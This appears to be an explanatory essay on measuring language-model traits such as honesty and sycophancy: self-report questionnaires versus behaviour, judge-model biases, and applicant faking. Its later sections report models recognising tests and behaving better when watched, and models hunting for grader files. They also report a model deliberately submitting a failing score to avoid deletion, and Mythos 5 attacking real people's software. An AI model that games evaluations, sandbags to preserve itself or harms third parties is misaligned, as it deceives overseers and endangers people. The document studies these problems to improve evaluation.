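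With the formulas used for the mock interviews, C1 is .30, D1 is .30 − .20 = .10, D2 is .30 − .55 = −.25, and method variance is .10 − (−.25) = .35. A model's honesty score on one kind of test predicts its honesty score on another kind only slightly better than it predicts its agreeableness score there. D2 is negative, as it was for the self-report models in the mock interviews, but much further below zero. The evaluator should conclude that these scores mostly reflect how models respond to each kind of test, and shouldn't publish any of them as "honesty" without naming the method.

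Unreliable scores wouldn't explain this result. If every score had a reliability of .60, correcting for unreliability would raise the three averages to .50, .92 and .33, and D2 would fall to −.42. Averaging each trait's three scores wouldn't solve the problem either, because the averages for two different traits would still correlate at (3 × .55 + 6 × .20) ÷ (3 + 6 × .30), or .59.

The next step is to find out which method is responsible. The same invented averages could break down like this.

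| Methods compared | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | | .70 |
| Scripted test only | | .35 |
| Judged conversation only | | .60 |
| Questionnaire and scripted test | .15 | .10 |
| Questionnaire and judged conversation | .25 | .20 |
| Scripted test and judged conversation | .50 | .30 |

The questionnaire causes most of the problem. Dropping it raises C1 to .50, D1 to .20 and D2 to about .03, and lowers method variance to about .18. The evaluator could reasonably report the questionnaire separately, as a measure of how models describe themselves, and investigate why the judge's ratings of different traits correlate at .60. But agreement between the two remaining methods doesn't prove that they are accurate. If both use obviously staged situations, their agreement may reflect how models behave when a situation looks staged.

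### Why honesty and sycophancy should overlap

A low correlation between scores for different traits can be a sign of a flawed test. A model that knows the right date but gives the wrong one to please a user is being sycophantic, and it is also being dishonest under any reasonable definition of honesty. Honesty and sycophancy scores should therefore correlate negatively. A correlation near zero would suggest that at least one test missed this behaviour or measured mostly noise.

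Honesty and sycophancy overlap only partly. A model that claims to have run a check it never ran is dishonest without being sycophantic, and one that comforts a user too readily may be sycophantic without saying anything it believes is false. An evaluator can use this partial overlap to predict the correlation between the two scores. Suppose that giving in to users despite knowing better accounts for a third of the variance in models' honesty scores and half of the variance in their sycophancy scores, and that the rest is unrelated. The correlation should then be about −√(⅓ × ½), or −.41. A result of −.40 would be evidence that the tests work, while −.90 would suggest that they measure almost the same thing.

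This also affects how to interpret D2, which treats all overlap between traits as a fault. In the invented case, honesty and sycophancy might correlate at .65 within a method and the other two pairs at .50, ignoring signs. Leaving out honesty and sycophancy, which ought to overlap, changes D2 from −.25 to −.20, so the conclusion stands, though it might not have if D2 had been −.05 to begin with.

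The prediction also depends on which meaning of honesty the evaluator uses. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared the patterns of activity that correspond to sycophancy and to six human personality traits in small language models. In preliminary results, sycophancy was most similar to extraversion, but it was also notably similar to honesty-humility. The suggested reason is that honesty-humility includes modesty, which could make a model more deferential. An evaluator who used the human honesty-humility scale to measure honesty might therefore find a weaker negative correlation with sycophancy, or even a positive one.

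### A questionnaire written for language models

A model's Big Five scores can fail to predict its behaviour either because its descriptions of itself are uninformative or because the human traits don't suit models. Juan Manuel Contreras tried to rule out the second explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* by writing 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every item 30 times in March 2026.

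Of these items, 240 asked the model how far it agreed with a statement about its behaviour. Factor analysis sorted 100 of them into five groups:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the problem.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- Guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: being original, confident and opinionated.
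- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, introductions and offers that nobody asked for.

The questionnaire was excellent by internal standards. The items within each factor were very consistent (Cronbach's alpha of at least .93), and Contreras found nearly the same factors when repeating the analysis on the other half of the runs.

But no sycophancy factor emerged. Contreras wrote 20 of the 240 statements to be about agreeing with users instead of disagreeing honestly. Nine of those 20 survived, spread across four of the five factors. For example, a model that reports voicing agreement with opinions it doesn't share scores lower on responsiveness, while one that reports caring more about accuracy than agreeableness scores higher on guardedness. Adding up the 20 answers and calling the total "sycophancy" would have combined several different things.

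Contreras then compared the self-reports with behaviour. Each model answered 20 everyday prompts five times, producing 2,500 samples. In one prompt, a user planned to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the samples on all five factors, but no judge rated models from its own company. A group of 151 people made 906 ratings of 300 of the samples. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

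| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

People and judge models largely agreed about how the tested models behaved, but the tested models' descriptions of themselves had almost no relation to people's ratings. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations as high as .55 to .78, depending on the factor. The result for guardedness is the most convincing. People rated it most reliably and agreed with the judges most closely on it, yet its correlation with self-report was slightly negative. Llama 4 Maverick described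 itself as a little less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

Verbosity may be an exception. Its correlation of .40 is about 70 per cent of the highest value that the noisy ratings allowed. But models that described themselves as verbose wrote hardly more words than the others (.12), and with so few models, the true value of the .40 correlation could be anywhere from −.18 to .70.

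In each of the other 60 items, the model read about a situation and chose what it would do from four options. These items covered the same 12 planned dimensions as the agree–disagree statements, so the two formats should have produced similar rankings of the models, but their scores correlated at −.067 on average. With only five scenarios per dimension, the scenario scores may have been noisy, which would pull the correlation towards zero. But both formats are self-reports, and an evaluator who had used one would have ranked the models in an order unrelated to the ranking from the other.

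The behavioural evidence is also limited because it rests on 20 prompts, which may not have given models much opportunity to show each tendency. When Contreras used only the four prompts written for each factor, the correlation for guardedness rose to .35 and the one for responsiveness fell to −.42. These correlations are based on six to nine ratings per model, so they are probably too noisy to interpret.

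### Do judge models share a standard with the models they rate?

For responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with the judge models' ratings (.53) than with people's ratings (.18). Perhaps language models learn a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. If so, an evaluator who used only judge models to check the questionnaire would conclude that it worked well.

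Contreras tested whether a single trait could explain all three correlations. Suppose that it does, and that it has a correlation of *a* with the self-reports, *b* with the judges' ratings and *c* with people's ratings. The correlations between the measures would then be:

- self-report and judges: *ab*
- people and judges: *bc*
- self-report and people: *ac*

Multiplying the top two gives *ab* × *bc* = *ac* × *b*². Since *b*² can't be more than 1, *ac* must be at least as large as that product, which is .32 with unrounded figures. But self-report and people correlated at only .18.

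Unlike the simpler comparison of .53 with .18, this test allows for noisy human ratings, which would lower both the .18 and the .59 in proportion. The difference between .53 and .18 was statistically significant (*p* = .042), but Contreras notes that it wouldn't survive a correction for testing all five factors.

The shortfall of .14 is suggestive, but its confidence interval runs from a shortfall of .36 to a surplus of .07, so a single trait remains possible. The interval for the correlation of .18 runs from −.21 to .46, which includes the .32 that a single trait would require. These intervals shrink with the square root of the number of models, so if the shortfall stayed at .14, excluding zero would take nearly 60 models. Contreras estimates that confirming even a true correlation of .40 would take about 50.

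The correlation between judges' ratings and self-reports rose from .53 to .67 after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. If the two do share a standard, it therefore isn't simply a preference for long or heavily formatted answers.

### Choosing the cases

Contreras correlated scores across different models. Researchers can also correlate them across versions of one model, personas a model plays, or repeated runs, but they would be answering a different question in each case.

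| Each case is | What a high correlation between two tests means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Models that score high on one test also score high on the other | There are few models, and many are related |
| A version of one model | Changes in training that move one score also move the other | A general improvement can move every score at once |
| A persona | The model applies a character description consistently | The result may not hold for the model without a persona |
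| A run | Random variation in one score coincides with variation in the other | It gives almost no information about differences between models |

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) measured the agreeableness of personas by questionnaire and their sycophancy by scripted test. Thirteen small open models played the same 275 personas. Each model rated every persona's agreeableness on 40 items and then, in character, answered prompts in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. Across the personas, agreeableness and sycophancy correlated at .87 in Llama 3.1 8B but −.48 in GPT-OSS 20B. The questionnaire's content alone makes some relationship likely, because one part of it measures a preference for avoiding conflict.

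When models are the cases instead, average agreeableness and average sycophancy correlate at about .70 across the 13 models, but almost all of that comes from the three with the highest averages on both (Qwen 3 0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B). Without them, the correlation is about −.1. Within each of the three, the more agreeable characters were no more sycophantic than the others, or were slightly less so. A weak model that agreed with everything would produce this pattern, because it would agree with every user and score in the middle of a questionnaire on which half the items are reversed. The .70 correlation may therefore reflect poor role-playing more than agreeableness.

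Persona results also don't describe the model that most people use. Llama 3.1 8B had a sycophancy rate of 36 per cent without a persona, compared with an average of 5 per cent when it played the characters.

Personas do make it practical to fill in a full matrix of traits and methods. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, had four models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters. They measured six narrow traits, such as respectfulness, by questionnaire, by choices in scenarios, and by open answers that a judge model scored. Scores for the same trait correlated at .73 on average across methods. In 68 per cent of 360 tests, that correlation was significantly above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits, both across methods and within a single method. Respectfulness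 met all these criteria in every test, while the correlation for creative imagination exceeded the within-method correlations in only 18 per cent of its tests.

These results are far better than those for Contreras's 25 models, but agreement was easier to achieve. All three methods started from the same character description and relied on what the same model had learned about how such a person behaves. When the description was only a sample of dialogue, the characters' behaviour correlated at .65 to .78 with the model's own questionnaire answers, but at .47 to .55 with ratings from users of a personality website. Noise in the users' ratings could explain part of that gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their matrix can't rule out a bias shared by all three methods.

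### Why related models don't count separately

Models from one developer share training data and methods, so testing four of them provides less evidence than testing four unrelated models. Suppose an evaluator tests 24 models, four from each of six families, and the scores of models in the same family correlate at .80 on each of two tests. If the two traits are unrelated, the correlation between them will vary by chance about as much as it would with roughly 8 independent models (24 ÷ (1 + 3 × .80 × .80)). A correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant with 24 independent models, and about .71 with 8.

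Counting runs as separate cases is a worse version of the same mistake. Contreras's factor analysis used 15 runs from each of 25 models, or 375 rows. Treating the rows as independent would have shrunk the margin of error on a correlation near zero from about .40 to .10. Contreras avoided this by giving each row a weight of one fifteenth.

A simple check is to leave out one developer at a time. When Contreras did this, no correlation of .20 or more changed sign, although the correlation between self-reported and human-rated verbosity ranged from .20 to .47. With more data, researchers can estimate correlations between and within model families separately. Linguists do the same with language families because related languages resemble one another. In one example from *Computational Typology* (2025), two features of grammar were clearly correlated across language families, but the correlation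 within families could have been anywhere from −.67 to .98.

Developers don't always disclose which models they built on. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM, a method that infers a model's ancestry from its outputs. PhyloLM treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the answer as a variant of that gene, then calculates the genetic distance between models.

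### Biases that judge models share

Judge models often rate longer answers higher. In Contreras's data, their ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. But people's ratings had a reliability of only .31, and correcting for that raises their correlation to .44 ÷ √.31, or .79. Noise may therefore explain most of the difference, so it isn't strong evidence that judges rely too much on length.

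Researchers can get more convincing evidence from a direct experiment, in which they add irrelevant padding to an answer and see whether the judge prefers it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a measure of this bias fell from .547 for a very small judge model to about .13 for a much stronger one, so better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it.

Judges can also favour models from their own family, but how often a judge prefers its own family's answers is a misleading measure of this bias because it also depends on how good those answers are. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare pairs of answers. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers 62.0 per cent of the time, while the Yi judge preferred Yi's 49.7 per cent of the time, which makes only the Qwen judge look biased. The other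 three judges in each case preferred Qwen's answers 54.4 per cent of the time and Yi's 42.1 per cent. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points, and the Yi judge's rate was lower because Yi's answers were weaker.

Across the four families, the extra support ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own answers. It remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for length and human judgements of quality. Familiarity is one likely reason, because judges tended to support text that was more predictable to them. The models date from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

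Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at .391 on average, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × .391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1 ÷ .391, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy.

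More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The three averaged 92 per cent accuracy, but their errors correlated at .56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six frontier models and five weaker open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier models, so greater independence is of little use if it comes from less accurate judges.

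Shared errors can also make a small difference between two models look significant. Up to 28 per cent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons reached significance only when they treated every judge's vote as independent evidence. The remedy is to average the votes on each test item and use the number of items, rather than votes, as the sample size.

Each of the usual remedies deals with a particular problem, and most can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

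| Remedy | What it deals with | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same judge | Random variation between runs | Any consistent bias |
| Swapping the order of two answers | A preference for the first or second position | Preferences for length or for a model family |
| Excluding judges from the tested model's family | Family preference | A standard that all the judges share |
| Controlling for length | A preference for long answers | Preferences for features nobody measured |
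| Adding judges from other developers | One judge's peculiarities | Errors common to most judges |
| Checking that the judges agree | A judge that differs from the rest | Errors common to most judges |
| Having people label a sample | Errors shared by the judges but not by people | Errors that people make too |

One warning sign is that automated judges agree more with one another than with human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Disagreement among the human raters can contribute to the pattern, so evaluators should also report how well those raters agree.

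Human labelling works only if people see the right cases. To save money, an evaluator might have people check only the answers on which the judges disagree. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9 per cent of them, and this procedure would have missed all of those errors. Checking a random sample is safer. All nine judges were wrong on about 5 per cent of the 1,000 items, so a sample of 20 would include none of these items about a third of the time, while a sample of 100 would almost always include a few.

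Sycophancy creates a further difficulty, because people who enjoy flattery may make the same mistake as the judges. For some items, the evaluator can avoid relying on anyone's impression by building a known answer into the item. For example, the evaluator can put an arithmetic error in a user's business plan. If a reply praises the plan without mentioning the error, a judge that gives the reply full marks is wrong, even if other judges agree.

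## Detecting faking and recognition of the test

A multitrait-multimethod matrix can show that a questionnaire measures something other than the trait, but not what it measures instead. With job applicants, psychologists suspect faking, which Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) define in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* as "deliberately self-presenting in an overly favorable light". Language models also describe themselves favourably, and some behave better when a situation looks like a test. This can happen for several reasons, most of them not deliberate, and evaluators need a different check for each.

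### Motive, ability and opportunity

People fake a test when they want something from it, know which answers will get it, and can give those answers without anyone noticing. A questionnaire makes this easy. A nursing applicant can guess that the hospital wants considerate people and claim to go out of their way to help others, and nobody will check. In an interview, they would have to make up a story about helping a colleague and keep it consistent when the interviewer asked for details. Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* presents automated video interviews as a possible alternative to self-reports because self-reports are easy to fake.

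Interviewees can still improve their scores. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* cites experiments in which people in mock interviews got higher ratings when told to answer as they would for a real job than when told to be honest.

Faking can change average scores, the order of applicants and the test's predictions by very different amounts. If every applicant adds half a point to their score, only the average changes. An employer who based the cut-off on scores from anonymous volunteers, who had no reason to fake, will then pass too many applicants.

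Some people fake much more than others. Suppose that 20 per cent of applicants raise their scores by one standard deviation and the rest answer honestly. Suppose also that honest scores follow a bell curve and that faking is unrelated to the trait or to job performance. The table compares this invented case with one in which everyone answers honestly.

| | Everyone honest | 20 per cent fake |
|---|---|---|
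| Average score, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with job performance | .30 | .28 |
| Share of the top 10 per cent who belong to the faking group | 20% | 55% |
| Average honest score of the top 10 per cent | 1.75 | 1.57 |

The correlation hardly changes, so an ordinary validity study would probably miss the problem. Yet if the employer hires the top 10 per cent, more than half the jobs go to people who faked. The fakers hired still average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on the trait, because this much faking can't lift someone low on the trait to the top, but the honest people hired average 2.0. A ranking of 40 language models could likewise be fairly accurate overall while the few at the top are there mainly because they describe themselves favourably.

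Faking could make an agreeableness test better at predicting job performance if the best fakers were also the best workers, as might happen in sales. The test's criterion validity would then rise even though it measured agreeableness less well.

### Applicants who expect software to score them

Applicants may behave differently if they think software will judge them. University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes a study of hundreds of online job seekers by Akshat Lakhiwal and colleagues. Those who knew an AI system would evaluate their recorded interviews admitted to exaggerating considerably more than those who expected a person, and an analysis of the videos confirmed this. The AI scorer rated people who exaggerated as highly as people who truthfully described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally gave the exaggerators lower ratings.

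People can also change their style without saying anything false. According to Petrova (2026), in *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical*, Goergen and colleagues found that people who expect an AI assessment present themselves as more analytical and less emotional. This could change who gets selected, particularly if only some applicants do it.

*Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (2025) reports evidence to the contrary from a field study of 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers. Applicants did less "extensive image creation" (inventing or borrowing experience) when the assessment was AI-assisted. They also deceived less in recorded interviews than in live ones. Human interviewers were poor at detecting deception, except for extensive faking in recorded interviews, so employers can't assume that a human reviewer would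 catch what the software misses.

These results may be compatible, since an applicant could exaggerate real experience more while inventing less. Applicants' beliefs about the software probably matter too, since some may expect it to detect lies while others have no idea what it measures. Lakhiwal describes applicants as "throwing the kitchen sink" at the interview because they don't know what the software measures. When the researchers explained what the system would look for, including facial expressions and keywords, and which qualities it would rate, applicants were as authentic as those who expected a human evaluator. An employer who wants to know how much applicants fake therefore has to test them with the same instructions real applicants get.

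### Four explanations for a model's good score

A model can score well on a character test for at least four reasons other than having the trait. More than one can apply at once, but different experiments reveal them.

| Explanation | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A learned habit of desirable self-description | Training has taught the model to say that it is kind and honest | Compare the model before and after that training, on both its self-reports and its conduct |
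| Recognition of what an item measures | The word "forgiving" reveals that an item is about agreeableness | Rewrite the items so that the trait is less obvious |
| Recognition of the test | The model notices that the company and emails in a scenario look invented | Add or remove signs of a test and leave the task unchanged |
| Training that rewards the tested behaviour | The developer has trained the model on similar sycophancy prompts | Test the same behaviour in formats that the developer didn't use in training |

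A model can recognise that an item is about agreeableness without trying to look agreeable. It may have learned that people who agree with one such statement usually agree with the others. A model that habitually describes itself as kind will do so whether or not it thinks anyone is testing it.

### Eight models that recognised the questionnaire

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' self-reports on questionnaires with the replies the models were likely to give to users. The questionnaires covered the Big Five and ten basic values, such as benevolence and power.

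For the second measure, Song and colleagues took 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as a sign of a trait or value if these ratings correlated at .30 or more with people's questionnaire scores for that trait or value. Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply, and averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for each trait and value. The researchers could then compare the resulting profile, which ranked a model's traits from strongest to weakest, with the profile from its questionnaire answers.

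| Profiles compared | Big Five | Ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | .77 | .74 |
| Long questionnaire and likely replies | .26 | .31 |
| Short questionnaire and likely replies | .11 | .28 |

The figures are rank correlations, averaged over the eight models. The .26 is a rough estimate, because it is based on ranking just five traits and the correlations for individual models ranged from −.50 to .90. But the questionnaires' rankings of the same five traits matched each other much more closely, and the researchers found a similar gap for the ten values.

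The models also recognised what the questionnaires were measuring. Song and colleagues showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of true matches a model finds with the share of its claimed matches that are correct. The models averaged .69 to .83 on the four questionnaires and .09 on the everyday queries and replies. GPT-OSS 120B scored .98 and 1.00 on the two Big Five questionnaires.

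The .09 probably exaggerates the difference in wording. A correlation of .30 means that a trait accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of a reply, so even a careful reader might not see the connection. The weak links also make the replies a noisy measure of traits. But when Song and colleagues checked the measure on people whose ratings they hadn't used to build it, these people did prefer replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles, so it was reasonable to expect some correspondence from the models.

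Recognising a trait when asked about it doesn't prove that recognition affects the answers. To test whether it does, the researchers reworded 84 items to make the trait harder to recognise. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". If a model's answers depend on recognising the trait, its answers to different items about that trait should agree less after the rewording. On the Big Five questionnaire, the share of variation in a model's answers that the intended trait explained fell from 49 to 24 per cent, and it fell in all eight models. The result was weaker on the values questionnaire, where the share fell from 53 to 43 per cent and declined in only five models.

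The rewritten items also matched the models' likely replies more closely, which suggests that hiding the trait improved the questionnaire. But a rewritten item can be a worse measure of the trait if, for example, someone keeps a conversation going out of politeness. Researchers who use such items should give both versions to people and check that the new ones still measure the trait.

Song and colleagues also tested whether models learn to describe themselves in desirable ways. They compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After tuning, the models' questionnaire scores for socially desirable values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. In their likely replies, the same values rose in 7 and fell in 5, about what chance would produce. Tuning also changed the replies in broadly similar ways across the four models, but the values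 that rose or fell in the replies weren't the ones that changed on the questionnaire.

Instruction tuning also made answers about the same value more consistent when the items were obvious. The value explained 42 per cent of the variation before tuning and 61 per cent afterwards. On the rewritten items, it explained 45 per cent both times. The evidence is thin because it comes from four models, and the Big Five questionnaire showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Still, tuning seems to have strengthened the models' response to words like "kind" more than it changed how they treat users.

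Role-playing also affected the questionnaire answers and the likely replies differently. When the researchers told models to answer as an 80-year-old or a left-wing person, for example, the questionnaire profiles mostly shifted in the same direction as real survey data for those groups, but more than three times as far. The likely replies changed too, but not in a way that resembled the human pattern. A developer who used the questionnaire to check a persona would be far too confident that the persona had worked.

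Song and colleagues acknowledge that choosing replies from a fixed list is not quite the same as free conversation, and that they used only one set of queries.

### How often models suspect a test

Estimates of evaluation awareness vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

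Anthropic itself found that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company used interpretability tools, which let researchers inspect this activity. Considering the possibility of a test is much more common than acting on it, so the two figures don't conflict.

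Models also rarely disclose that they have recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI testing in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The corresponding figures for the previous model were 72 and 11 per cent. An evaluator who searched transcripts for phrases like "this is a test" would have concluded that awareness was falling when it had risen.

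A high rate of suspicion in tests means little without the rate in ordinary use. A model that wondered whether it was being tested in every conversation would score 100 per cent, yet be unable to tell tests from ordinary use. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports both rates for unstated suspicion, which researchers inferred from models' internal activity. They found it in 16 per cent of safety tests and 26 per cent of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1 per cent of normal use, so those models could tell the difference at least some of the time.

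Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of test cases. Suppose also that it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and otherwise acts as it would in real use, where it suspects nothing. Its real rate of misconduct is then 2 per cent divided by the share of test cases in which it had no suspicion:

| Share of test cases in which the model suspects a test | Implied rate in real use |
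|---|---|
| 16% | 2 ÷ .84 = 2.4% |
| 43% | 2 ÷ .57 = 3.5% |
| 96% | 2 ÷ .04 = 50% |

If suspicion has no effect on behaviour, the real rate is 2 per cent in every row. An evaluator therefore can't use the share of suspicious cases to judge how far to trust the score.

### What suspicion does to behaviour

Some experiments find that models behave better when they recognise a test, as evaluators fear. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it.

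peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a very cheap version of this experiment. The task was a honeypot that tempts models to cheat, and the only change was a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1 it went only from 57 to 53 per cent. Without the line, the newer model cheated about 40 per cent less than the older one, and with it about 87 per cent less. Both versions of the test put the models in the same order, but they give very different impressions of how much had improved.

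Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a honeypot. Its low cheating rate on most honeypots may therefore partly reflect skill at recognising them. peralice did this work in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative.

In contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they tested did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Their study, done at OpenAI, examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation produced no significant change. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions.

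The gap itself could arise because the test cases are harder than the real ones, even when researchers try to match them. The experiment is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same. One line may have had such a large effect on Fable 5.2 because it announced a test and also said that the test measured the agent's behaviour, which is a strong hint about the objective. A model that notices a test but guesses its purpose wrongly might do worse than one that doesn't notice the test. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated the wrong objective.

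Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

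Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe nothing is real. This is sensible because a model that can wrongly decide people are simulated may do so after release. Good behaviour from a suspicious model is weaker evidence, because the suspicion could have caused it.

Later models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The cause could be better training or newer models recognising the test. Repeating the same test can't distinguish these explanations, so the evaluators would need to vary how much the situation looks like a test and check whether the improvement persists.

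### Training that rewards the test

A model can also learn to produce whatever its grader rewards. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the results whether the model has learned to help users or to get high scores.

A developer could separate the two by teaching a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, and seeing which it follows. Repeating this test on versions from several stages of one training run would show whether the model follows the grader more often as training goes on. The finished model would need its own test, because later safety training might change the result.

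Hobbhahn describes models that reason about "what the grader wants" and search for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. The applicants who tried every tactic they could think of in their interviews were also guessing at an evaluator's criteria. A model has usually had far more practice at this, because its training may include many thousands of graded attempts.

Training can improve a model's sycophancy score without making the model less sycophantic in general. Suppose a developer trains a model with a judge that rewards standing firm when a user disputes a date. The model may learn to stand firm in general, in which case the higher score reflects a real improvement. Or it may learn to stand firm in short disputes about facts but still praise bad business plans. The developer can distinguish these outcomes only with tests that differ from the training in topic, format and judge.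 Those tests lose their value as evidence once the developer starts training on them too.

### Where the comparison with human faking fails

Faking, as Dunlop and colleagues define it, is deliberate. An applicant who fakes has a view of their own agreeableness and reports a higher level. A model may have no more accurate view of itself to misreport. If training has made "I go out of my way to help people" the most likely answer, the model can give it without comparing it to any view of itself. Calling that "faking" suggests that the model has a concealed self, which nobody has shown.

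Some cases look more like strategy. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers on a test, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Such written reasoning is some evidence of intent, but evaluators should be careful with it because Mythos 5's stated reasons for attacking were often invalid.

Evaluators can interpret a score without knowing whether the model is hiding its conduct on purpose. If a model's sycophancy rate is 5 per cent when a situation looks like a test and 20 per cent when it doesn't, the 5 per cent is the wrong figure for predicting ordinary use, whatever produced the difference. Intent matters more for what the developer does next. The developer might only need a better test if the difference comes from a habit of self-description, but would have reason to doubt the model's other scores too if the model is hiding its conduct on purpose.

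Models also have an advantage as research subjects. An applicant who does the same interview twice, once honestly and once to impress, will remember the first attempt. An evaluator can run a model hundreds of times under each condition without it remembering earlier runs, and can therefore measure the effect of a cue much more precisely.

### Remedies from personality testing

Psychologists have tried to make questionnaires harder to fake, and most of their methods need changes before they suit models.

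**Forced choice** makes a respondent pick between statements that sound equally good, such as "I meet my deadlines" and "I listen patiently". The statements in each pair have to be equally desirable for the respondent. An assistant's training may favour patience over punctuality, so evaluators would have to match statements using ratings from models rather than from job applicants. They would also have to swap the order of the options.

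The scoring causes a further problem because, in the simplest version, every choice gives a point to one trait at the expense of another, so all respondents end up with the same total. A model that is high on every trait can't score high on all of them. With five traits whose scores vary equally, the correlations between traits must average −.25, which is −1 ÷ (5 − 1), whatever the respondents are like. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, these correlations would look like discriminant evidence even though the arithmetic produced them. More complex statistical models can recover scores that are comparable between respondents, but they depend on well-matched statements.

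**Desirability scales** contain claims that are too good to be true, such as "I have never been late for anything". A person who agrees with many of them is probably exaggerating. But some unusually conscientious people will also score high, and correcting for the scale penalises them for being conscientious. The items work even less well for a chatbot, because it can truthfully say it has never been late. An evaluator could write new items about things models get wrong, such as "I have never given a user false information". Agreement would show that the self-description is inaccurate, but not whether the cause is self-flattery or ignorance.

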